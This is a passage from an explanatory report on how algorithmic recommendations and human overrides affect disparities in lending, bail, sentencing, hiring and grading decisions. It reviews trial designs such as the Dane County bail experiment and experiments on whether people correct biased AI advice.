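The term $a-f$ is how much a favourable recommendation raises an applicant's chance of a loan. For group B it is 90 − 10 = 80 points under the current overrides, and 95 − 20 = 75 points once officers treat B like A. Correcting the model gives 10 more applicants in every 100 a favourable recommendation, so it removes 10 × 0.80 = 8 points of the disparity if done before the overrides are corrected, or 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 points if done after. An analyst could average the two figures, but this would only be a convention for dividing the extra half point between the model and the overrides.

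The order of correction makes only half a point of difference here, but it can make a much larger one. If officers ignored the model's recommendations for group B altogether, correcting the model first would remove none of the disparity, while correcting it after correcting the overrides would still remove 7.5 points.

The calculation also assumes that officers keep overriding the model at the same rates after it changes. They might notice that it now recommends more applicants from group B, become suspicious, and accept only 80% of those approvals. B's approval rate would then be 52% (60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.10), so the correction would remove 2 points of the disparity instead of 8. If officers came to trust the model more and accepted 95%, the correction would remove 11 points.

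Even officers who keep their old habits may treat the 10 newly recommended applicants differently, since these are probably borderline cases. If officers approve 7 of the 10 instead of 9, the correction removes 6 points. Override rates recorded under the old model are therefore only a rough guide to override rates under a new one.

### Why all three arrangements are needed

The sum does not show whether group B would be better off if the lender had never bought the model, because that depends on what the officers would do alone. Suppose their unaided decisions would have produced a gap of 6 points. The gap is 15 points with the model's assistance, so introducing the model added 9. The model alone produces a gap of 10 points, so assisted decisions have a larger gap than either the officers or the model alone.

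Now suppose the officers alone would have produced a gap of 20 points. The same biased model, with the same overrides, would have reduced the gap by 5 points, and withdrawing the model would harm group B. The lender's records of recommendations and overrides would look the same in both situations.

The 9-point and 8-point figures are both correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. Withdrawing the model would remove 9 points, while correcting only its recommendations would remove 8. Deciding a case from scratch is also a different task from reviewing a recommendation, so the 6-point gap does not measure the officers' share of the 15.

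Research on accuracy also supports comparing all three: people alone, AI alone, and people assisted by AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people assisted by AI performed better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. A study that compared only people with and without AI would usually have found that the AI helped, and might have missed that the AI did better alone. These results do not show how the combinations affected disparities.

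### Outcomes that nobody observes

The example assumed that the lender knows which applicants are equally qualified. In practice, the selective labels problem makes this hard to know. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the model's predictions against repayment records when it would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, but not when it would have approved someone they had refused, because there was no loan.

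The three arrangements also differ in how easily researchers can test them. Researchers can run the model on old cases at any time. But if an officer has decided a case with the model's help, nobody can see what that officer would have decided without it. Comparing decisions from the year before the model was introduced with those from the year after doesn't solve this, because the applicants or the economy may also have changed.

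### Showing the recommendation at random

One solution is to randomize, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. A person still makes every decision, so a court can run such a trial even where the law forbids automated decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can use this design to measure exactly how much the recommendations change the rate of wrong decisions, even though the rate itself remains unknown.

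This example uses invented figures for 1,000 defendants in each half of a bail trial. A decision counts as wrong if the judge requires bail from someone who would have complied without it, or releases someone who is later rearrested.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and complied | 550 | 580 | +30 |
| Released and rearrested | 150 | 140 | −10 |
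| Bail required, would have complied if released | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Bail required, would have been rearrested if released | unknown | unknown | +10 |

Because defendants were assigned to the two halves at random, both halves should contain the same number of people who would comply if released. If the half with recommendations has 30 more of them among those released, it must have 30 fewer among those who had to post bail. The recommendations therefore prevented 40 wrong decisions per 1,000: 30 that would have required bail from someone who would comply, and 10 that would have released someone who wouldn't.

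Two assumptions matter besides random assignment. First, the recommendation must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. Second, seeing a recommendation in one case must not change how the judge decides later cases.

Researchers can do the same calculation separately for each group, but this does not quite give the change in unwarranted disparity. Suppose the recommendations spare 30 compliant people per 1,000 from bail in both groups. If 900 of every 1,000 people in one group would comply and 600 in the other, the release rate among compliant people rises by 3.3 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. To calculate these increases, researchers need to know how many people in each group would comply, which they cannot learn from the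 trial alone.

The trial also has no cases in which the model decides alone, so researchers can only set limits on how well it would do. They know what happened when the model recommended bail and the judge released the person anyway. But when the model recommended release and the judge required bail, they have to consider two extremes, that all of these people would have complied if released or that none would. The more often the judge overrules the model in this way, the further apart the limits are.

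### The Dane County bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people on their age and criminal history without using race or gender. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return to court.

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Nobody but the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one half of the trial. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers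 about the person's job, family or time in the area.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 76% when the judge could. But seeing the recommendation made no clear difference to the rate of wrong decisions, overall or within the white and non-white groups.

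Following the tool's recommendations alone would have meant requiring cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. Among the 943 cases decided without the printout, the tool recommended bail in 195 where the judge did not require it, so the researchers could see what those people did (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, an earlier version of the paper). In another 89 cases, the tool recommended release and the judge required bail. Depending on what those 89 people would have done without bail, the difference between the tool's error rate and the judge's could vary by 19 percentage points (2 × 89 / 943). Using both halves of the trial and other facts about the cases narrows this range.

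Even on the assumptions most favourable to the tool, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The results were clear for non-white people, for whom the tool's overall error rate was also higher, but inconclusive for white people. Making its recommendations binding would therefore have risked imposing much unnecessary bail, particularly on non-white people.

Whether the tool did worse overall depends on how much weight unnecessary bail deserves. When the outcome was a new crime of any kind, the researchers could be confident that the judge did better only if they counted unnecessary bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is rearrested. The tool did not clearly do better at any weighting they tried. They also tested an open language model, Llama 3, which was again harsher than the judge in every group. Llama 3 is now old, but researchers could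 test a newer model on the same cases without a new trial, because the method needs only the new model's recommendations.

The counts published by Imai and colleagues allow a simple comparison of how often different groups had to post cash bail.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 29% | 30% |
| White men | 24% | 27% |
| All men | 26% | 28% |
| All women | 21% | 16% |

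The racial gap among men narrowed by just over one point before rounding, which could easily be chance. The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12.

These are raw gaps, which may partly reflect differences in behaviour. To compare people who posed the same risk, Imai and colleagues had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later conduct. Under that assumption, the recommendations had no clear effect on racial differences among men and seemed to widen the gender gap. There were too few women to study racial differences among them. The assumption is doubtful because the judge also heard about jobs and families, so the researchers checked how the results would change if some relevant information was missing. The results stayed largely the same, although the estimates for women became very uncertain.

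The finding on race is imprecise. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction for the change in the racial gap, so the trial could have missed an effect larger than the entire original gap.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, is more reassuring on this point. It found that the recommendations influenced decisions, especially in high-risk cases. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the recommendation was shown, compared with 58% when it was hidden. But there was no statistically significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

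Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the bail decision changed the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. Neither explanation implies that a more accurate tool would leave racial disparities unchanged elsewhere.

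### Comparing strict and lenient judges

The second design uses a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so it needs no experiment. Researchers extend the trend across strict and lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They used this method to estimate the disparity among New York's bail judges.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* applies the same method to a model's recommendations by following a second trend alongside the first. The figures below are invented and cover one racial group.

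| | Share of defendants released | Released defendants who commit misconduct | Released defendants who commit misconduct and whom the model would also release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Middling judge | 70% | 23% | 13% |
| Lenient judge | 80% | 26% | 14% |
| Extended to a judge who releases everyone | 100% | 32% | 16% |

So 32% of the group would commit misconduct if released, and the model would recommend release for half of them (16/32). If the model recommends release for 70% of the whole group, it recommends release for 79% of those who would comply, because (70 − 16)/(100 − 32) = 54/68. Repeating the calculation for another group gives both gaps needed to calculate the model's unwarranted disparity.

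Looking only at people whom judges released would give a wrong estimate. Among those the strict judge released, the model would have released 60% of the people who committed misconduct (12/20), but the true figure for the group is 50%.

The method assumes that each judge sees similar defendants and that a released person behaves the same way whichever judge made the decision. Judges need not agree on who is risky, so a lenient judge may jail someone a strict one would release. The assumption most open to doubt is about how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. If misconduct in the example rose to 36% instead of 32%, the model's release rate among people who would comply would be 84%, not 79%.

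This design can measure the disparity in judges' decisions and in a model's recommendations. But if every judge saw the model's output, as New York's judges typically did with their checklist, the design cannot show what the model changed. Showing recommendations at random would reveal that effect, and comparing judges would provide the missing estimate of how many people in each group would comply. A court with enough judges could do both at once.

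### When people change with experience

A trial that shows recommendations in some cases and hides them in others can underestimate the tool's effect if people learn from the recommendations they see. After a few months, a judge may have learned which kinds of defendants the tool rates as risky and may apply the same pattern when the recommendation is hidden. Decisions in the two groups of cases would then look alike, even though the tool had influenced both.

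Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that such a trial mixes together. They define them for outcomes such as patients' health, but the same definitions work for a disparity. Suppose the loan officers in the earlier example would produce these gaps at the end of a year:

| Officers' experience with the model | Gap |
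|---|---|
| Have never seen its recommendations | 6 points |
| See a recommendation for the first time | 9 points |
| Have seen a recommendation in every case all year | 15 points |
| Saw one in every case until now, but must decide this case without it | 11 points |

The immediate effect of the model is 3 points (9 − 6), and the habituation effect, which comes from getting used to it, is another 6 (15 − 9). They add up to the global effect of 9 points, the difference between always having the model and never having it. The skilling effect, the change that remains when the model is gone, is 5 points (11 − 6).

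A trial that switched the recommendations on and off at random would expose every officer to the model in about half of their cases. If this produced half of the habituation and skilling effects, the gap would be 12 points with recommendations (9 + 3) and 8.5 without them (6 + 2.5). The estimated effect of the model would then be 3.5 points, although using it in every case would add 9. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect of 3 points and miss the effects of anything officers learned later.

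Learning can also make a model look worse than it is. If officers began by trusting it too much and gradually learned when to doubt it, an early result would overstate the harm. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising case by case gives biased results whether people grow more trusting over time, start to ignore alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on the model. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in people's behaviour.

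In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, so recommendations in earlier cases could have influenced later decisions. Imai and colleagues tested for this influence and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. Restricting the analysis to first arrests prevents a person's own earlier case from affecting a later one, but the judge could still have learned from other people's cases. The lack of a visible effect on racial disparities therefore does not rule out a change that affected both groups of cases.

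Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. One group would always see the model's recommendations, and another would never see them. Members of a third group would start seeing them at different times, and members of a fourth would begin with them and lose them at different times. At any point, comparing new users with people who have never had the model gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new users gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just lost the model with those who never had it gives the skilling effect.

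A lender that wants only the global effect could run a simpler trial in which each officer either always or never sees the recommendations. This might give a more precise estimate from the same number of officers. Both designs assume that officers are not influenced by colleagues who have the model, which is questionable in a shared office. They also need many decision-makers, so they suit a bank with hundreds of loan officers much better than a court with a few bail judges.

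## Whether people notice and correct a biased recommendation

Nobody can be sure from court or bank records which recommendations were biased, so it is hard to say which ones the decision-maker should have overridden. Several research groups have avoided this problem by deliberately adding a bias or error to the advice and observing how people respond.

A group bias is harder to notice than a simple mistake. In the earlier lending example, the model recommends refusing ten more of every 100 applicants in group B than it would if it treated equally qualified applicants alike, but each of those refusals could look like an ordinary borderline case. To notice the bias, a loan officer would have to track recommendations across many applicants or know which facts the model weighs unfairly. To correct it, the officer would also have to work out which refusals to reverse.

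### Hiring and lending professionals

For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals who make such decisions in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

The professionals assessed real applicants, 528 members of the public who had done a summing task and played a trust game earlier in 2023. In the task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the game, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back. Each professional saw twelve pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that applicant had repaid.

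Professionals were randomly assigned to three groups: 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a "fair" model and 477 saw grades from a "generic" one. Both models used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair model was fair only in that it left out gender and nationality, so income or education could still have acted as proxies for them.

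The researchers told the professionals with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair model that relying on it would not. Everyone with a model could also see how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. Even so, the professionals were no more willing to follow the fair model than the generic one. The full report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that participants rated the two models as equally fair.

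Neither model had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this small influence was enough to change which applicants they favoured, other things being equal.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| With the fair model | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
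| With the generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals' own preferences also persisted. Those who said before the task that they preferred men or Germans chose more of them, to about the same extent with either model as with no model. This somewhat eases the worry, similar to Khan's, that a fair model helps prejudiced users discriminate more precisely, but it also means that the fair model did not restrain them.

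Ignoring most of the advice did not make the professionals' decisions better. Bankers with the generic model chose applicants who had repaid 110 units on average, about the same as if they had chosen at random. Following every recommendation would have raised the figure to 120, compared with 115 for the fair model. In hiring, professionals with the generic model chose people who solved 60 sums, while the model's choices solved 65. The models' advantages are probably overstated, since the models scored the same people whose results they were trained on. Still, the professionals seem to have picked up the generic model's bias against women without following it enough to benefit from its predictions.

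EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people making a dozen quick choices from short profiles without learning how any of them turned out. Participants also had a reason to disregard the warning, because they were paid for performance and the generic model picked better performers. Employers and banks can face the same conflict when an unfair model predicts better than a fair one.

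### Recommendations biased by race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) controlled exactly how racially biased the AI's recommendations were. They recruited 528 US participants online and asked them to choose candidates to interview for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Each vacancy had five male candidates: two white, two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one who was clearly unqualified. Names and membership of student societies signalled race, and the researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates were about equally strong. Participants had to pick three, so anyone who passed over the unqualified candidate had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

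Each participant first chose without advice, then handled three more vacancies with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was neutral, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased. The moderate bias matched how often three real language models had preferred white candidates, and the researchers also tested the same bias in reverse. When the bias was severe, the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

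| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants were even-handed without advice, and when the AI was moderately biased they matched its bias almost exactly. They clearly departed from its recommendations only when the bias was severe, and then by about ten percentage points. The departures were slightly larger for low-status jobs, where participants favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the AI always did and 14% when it never did. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says, "Unless bias is obvious,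 people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

Participants' response to the moderate bias may not reflect willingness, because they had no real chance to see it. Each of them handled only one vacancy with moderately biased advice, which isn't enough to reveal that an AI favours white candidates three times out of four. A recruiter who screens hundreds of applicants could in principle notice, but only by keeping a tally by race. The severe bias, by contrast, was visible within a single vacancy.

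Distrusting the advice did not reliably protect people from it. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor after the task, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still cut the chance of favouring white candidates by 45 percentage points. Other participants said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Their choices moved by only 4 points on average when severe bias fitted racial stereotypes about job status, but by 49 points when it went against them. These comparisons are exploratory, but they suggest that employers can't find out how much a model influences their recruiters by asking them.

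Because participants followed bias in both directions, human reviewers might protect white applicants no better than Black ones. Most of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues audited favoured Black names, by 3 points at most. This bias is far smaller than the moderate bias in this experiment, so reviewers would probably find it even harder to notice. The University of Washington article cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject applicants without human review.

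### Marks that were too harsh or too lenient

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on an error that was much easier to detect. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and they randomly assigned both this label and the direction of the error. The teachers then gave their own mark.

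| Suggested mark | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh marks, the raw difference is 0.20 points. Adjusting for differences between the teachers gives an estimate that the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, which is 22% of 1.38. For lenient marks the difference was not significant, but the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with the label adding 0.4 points to the error or removing 0.6. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

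Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark removed a little over half of the three-point error, and those who thought an AI had given it removed a little under half, so most of the uncorrected error was not due to the AI label. Under either label, teachers corrected lenient errors less than harsh ones.

It is unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. However, they measured this belief only after the teachers had marked the work, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. The effect also appeared stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasizes this pattern, but the researchers advise caution because the estimates for some of the groups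 overlap.

This experiment tests deference to an error but did not vary the student's gender or ethnicity, so the results cannot show whether teachers correct mistakes more readily for some students than for others. Deference could still preserve a disparity if a model's harsh errors fell mostly on one group. Suppose a model marks 20 of every 100 scripts in group 1 three points too low, and 40 of every 100 in group 2. Without review, students lose an average of 0.6 points in group 1 and 1.2 in group 2, a gap of 0.6. The gap shrinks to 0.32 if teachers leave 1.58 points of each error in place, and to 0.28 if they leave 1.38. Teachers who correct both groups' scripts alike would therefore remove about half of the disparity, and the AI label would make only a small difference.

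Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) have registered a trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, that should provide more direct evidence. It will vary the student's name on identical work and test whether AI support changes any resulting gap in marks.

### Why an explanation can increase bias

A common proposal is to show decision-makers how the model reached its recommendation so that they can spot a bad reason. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 online participants, who judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time.

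The researchers took real loan records and added an invented gender to each, so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. One model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's college instead, and since some were women's colleges, it could penalise women through a proxy. Participants judged ten applicants at a time, five men and five women. The model always predicted that three of the men but only two of the women would repay on time.

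Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the prediction. They were more likely than people without a chart to call the model unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included college. A long negative bar beside "female" is an obvious reason to suspect bias, but to someone who doesn't know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college, a long negative bar beside its name looks like a judgment of the college.

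With either model, the charts led participants to approve fewer women, which widened the approval gap between women and men. So the participants who saw gender on the chart were more aware of the bias but made less equal decisions.

Participants' written comments suggest that the charts gave people reasons to agree with the model. Participants without charts judged colleges by their own sense of reputation, while those with charts tended to adopt the model's view. One of those with charts wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

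Many participants who saw gender on the chart wrote that they were trying to ignore it. This is hard because the prediction already includes gender. Suppose a woman's job and loan size add 3 points to her score, and being female subtracts 4. Her total is −1, so the model predicts late repayment. Someone who ignores the gender bar but accepts the prediction is still using gender. To remove its effect, they would have to add the 4 points back, which brings the total to 3 and changes the prediction. Goyal and colleagues describe participants who agreed with a "late" prediction because the negatives seemed to outweigh the positives, even though the positives would have been larger without the biased feature.

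The researchers measured fairness by comparing approval rates for women and men. They had made repayment differ by gender in the data, so even perfectly accurate decisions would show some gap. The charts also made participants more accurate. The safest interpretation is that the explanations moved participants' decisions closer to the model's, including its bias. In every condition, participants still approved women and men at more similar rates than the model did.

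### Bias warnings in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result with a different kind of chart. The chart indicated how biased the model was overall, which ethnic group it disadvantaged, and which inputs contributed most to the bias, rather than explaining an individual prediction.

The participants were 48 US adults without relevant expertise, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates with realistic criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a bias chart. The average gap between their accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 points when they decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with recommendations and charts. Gaps between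 male and female candidates fell similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The experiment didn't use an AI model. The researchers assigned the recommendations so that they were right half the time for each race and sex, and generated the bias charts at random. A chart showing high bias therefore gave no information about the recommendation beside it, and none of the recommendations favoured either race. Because participants never received a biased recommendation, the study can't show whether they would correct one, only whether they become more even-handed when a chart reminds them of bias.

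The sample of 48 participants is small, but a more serious problem is that each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. The researchers calculated each person's racial gap, ignored its direction, and averaged the results. With only four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points. With 16 of each, it changes the gap by about 6. Luck alone therefore produces much larger gaps when people make fewer decisions.

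The last row of this table gives the average gap to expect from people who have no racial bias and are right 60% of the time.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendations (16) | With recommendations and bias charts (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in accuracy, as reported | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Before the study, Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter significantly. That is hard to reconcile with the figures above, in which chance accounts for the whole decline. Their other fairness measures have the same weakness because they also average the sizes of gaps and ignore their direction. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions and with recommendations that are actually biased would be much more informative.

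For now, the study is weak evidence that bias charts work. It does not contradict the loan experiment, which tested explanations of individual predictions. Participants also found the system significantly harder to use with the charts.

### When people did correct the model

Participants in the loan experiment made their decisions more equal when they learned that the model was biased and could also see how the bias entered each prediction. After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues disclosed that the model had approved women at about two-thirds the rate of men, below the 80% rule of thumb in US anti-discrimination law. Some participants whose model used applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were mostly for women.

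The disclosure led people who already had the bar charts to approve more women. The gap between women and men clearly narrowed when the bias came through colleges, but the change was too uncertain to draw a conclusion when the bias came directly from gender. The disclosure did not make decisions more equal among people without charts. Those of them who learned about the women's colleges were more likely to call the model unfair, but they couldn't see how much an applicant's college had affected the prediction.

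This is a limited success, because participants with both charts and disclosure made decisions no more equal than participants with neither. The disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the charts. A lender that already shows its staff such explanations has good reason to tell them about known biases too, but the experiment doesn't support introducing both to make decisions fairer.

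Approving one more woman in each set of ten applicants would have closed the gap. But participants saw the applicants one at a time and had little way of telling which rejected woman most deserved approval. Some settled for a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model. Others saw nothing to correct, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

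People also seem to do better when they have their own way of finding the right answer. The Greek teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the proper mark by counting, and they removed about half of the error. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so the recommendation may have just broken a tie. Recruiters might object more often if a model passed over someone who was clearly stronger. But real work lacks a list like the teachers', and departing from advice is not enough, since the Joint Research Centre's professionals did so constantly and chose no better than chance.

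The content of a warning may also matter. In the tissue-sample experiments by Vicente and Matute, people made fewer errors with the AI if they knew how often it was wrong. The Joint Research Centre gave its participants a vaguer warning that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They followed the model as much as others followed the fair one. These experiments differ too much for a firm comparison. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers in the teacher study, told Monash University that people need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. She and her colleagues are developing a training programme based on this idea, but have not yet shown that it works.

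There is less evidence that making people aware of their own bias helps. According to the University of Washington, bias fell by 13% among participants who took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. In the paper, the 13% is a trend for people who took the test first to choose more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and no individual comparison was statistically significant. There was also no sign that the test helped people resist biased advice in particular. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in recruitment made no clear difference either.

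Thirteen of the Joint Research Centre's professionals later took part in interviews and workshops, where they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An explicit instruction from the employer, such as to discount the part of a grade that comes from gender, might therefore work where a general warning about discrimination did not, but Gaudeul and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

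## Whether overrides narrow or widen disparities in practice

An override can correct a model's bias or introduce a new one, and records from courts, agencies and employers contain examples of both. A finding that people narrowed a disparity can depend on whether they were compared with the model alone or with people working without it. In one American child-welfare agency, the racial gap when workers could override the model was less than half of what the model alone would have produced, but almost the same as before the agency had a model.

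### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report scoring each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests produced a recommendation to detain, and judges received this recommendation in about 16% of cases. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

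Some of these overrides only reflect a judge's wish to release more people, or fewer. To separate that wish from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80% with the lowest scores would have given a rate of 14%, the judge's overrides raised the rate by 3 percentage points. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated the tool's rate from the differences between strict and lenient judges.

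On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. If everyone had been released, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges chose to release. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% to 10% split in the 2025 journal version.

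The researchers measured disparity separately from accuracy, by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller disparity than the tool would have produced, so for most judges discretion did not make release decisions fairer. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer, although they did not eliminate the disparity. The less accurate judges were therefore probably not trading accuracy for racial equality.

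### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into those with a reasonable chance of beating the tool and the rest. The better judges did not override the tool less often than the others. Both groups released similar shares of defendants at every score and gave similar weight to the facts the tool used, such as whether someone was on probation. Experience, race, gender and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

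The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the tool left out. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group of judges using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so the other facts they considered must have helped, whereas the weaker judges did worse than their model.

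Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, so most of what they knew was in the report. Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as posing a threat to others, which does predict misconduct. For defendants with the same score, they set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report contained nothing about a defendant's finances. Better judges more often attached conditions such as drug and alcohol treatment (by 9 percentage points) or pretrial supervision (by 13).

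Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rate hardly changed. The fall was concentrated among defendants who seemed typical of people arrested for serious violence, a category in which the researchers included non-white defendants. A judge could therefore add to a racial disparity for a few days at a time while applying the same standard to all defendants in ordinary weeks.

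In a survey, the weaker judges reported giving far more weight to demographic factors such as race in money bail decisions than the better judges did. The better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. The differences in performance were fairly stable, as a judge who did 1 point worse than another, relative to the tool, in the first half of the period tended to do about 0.7 points worse in the second.

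### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for defendants who were and weren't eligible for a score. They also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion from prison or jail. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the scores, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion received it.

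Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentences statewide, even though Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly without the scores, which may be why the scores added little to the gap. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences.

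Some courts relied on the tool much more than others, which the researchers measured by how sharply leniency changed at the cutoff. In the courts that relied on it most, racial disparities grew after the tool was introduced. Part of the growth came from the scores and part from overrides, which favoured white defendants with high scores.

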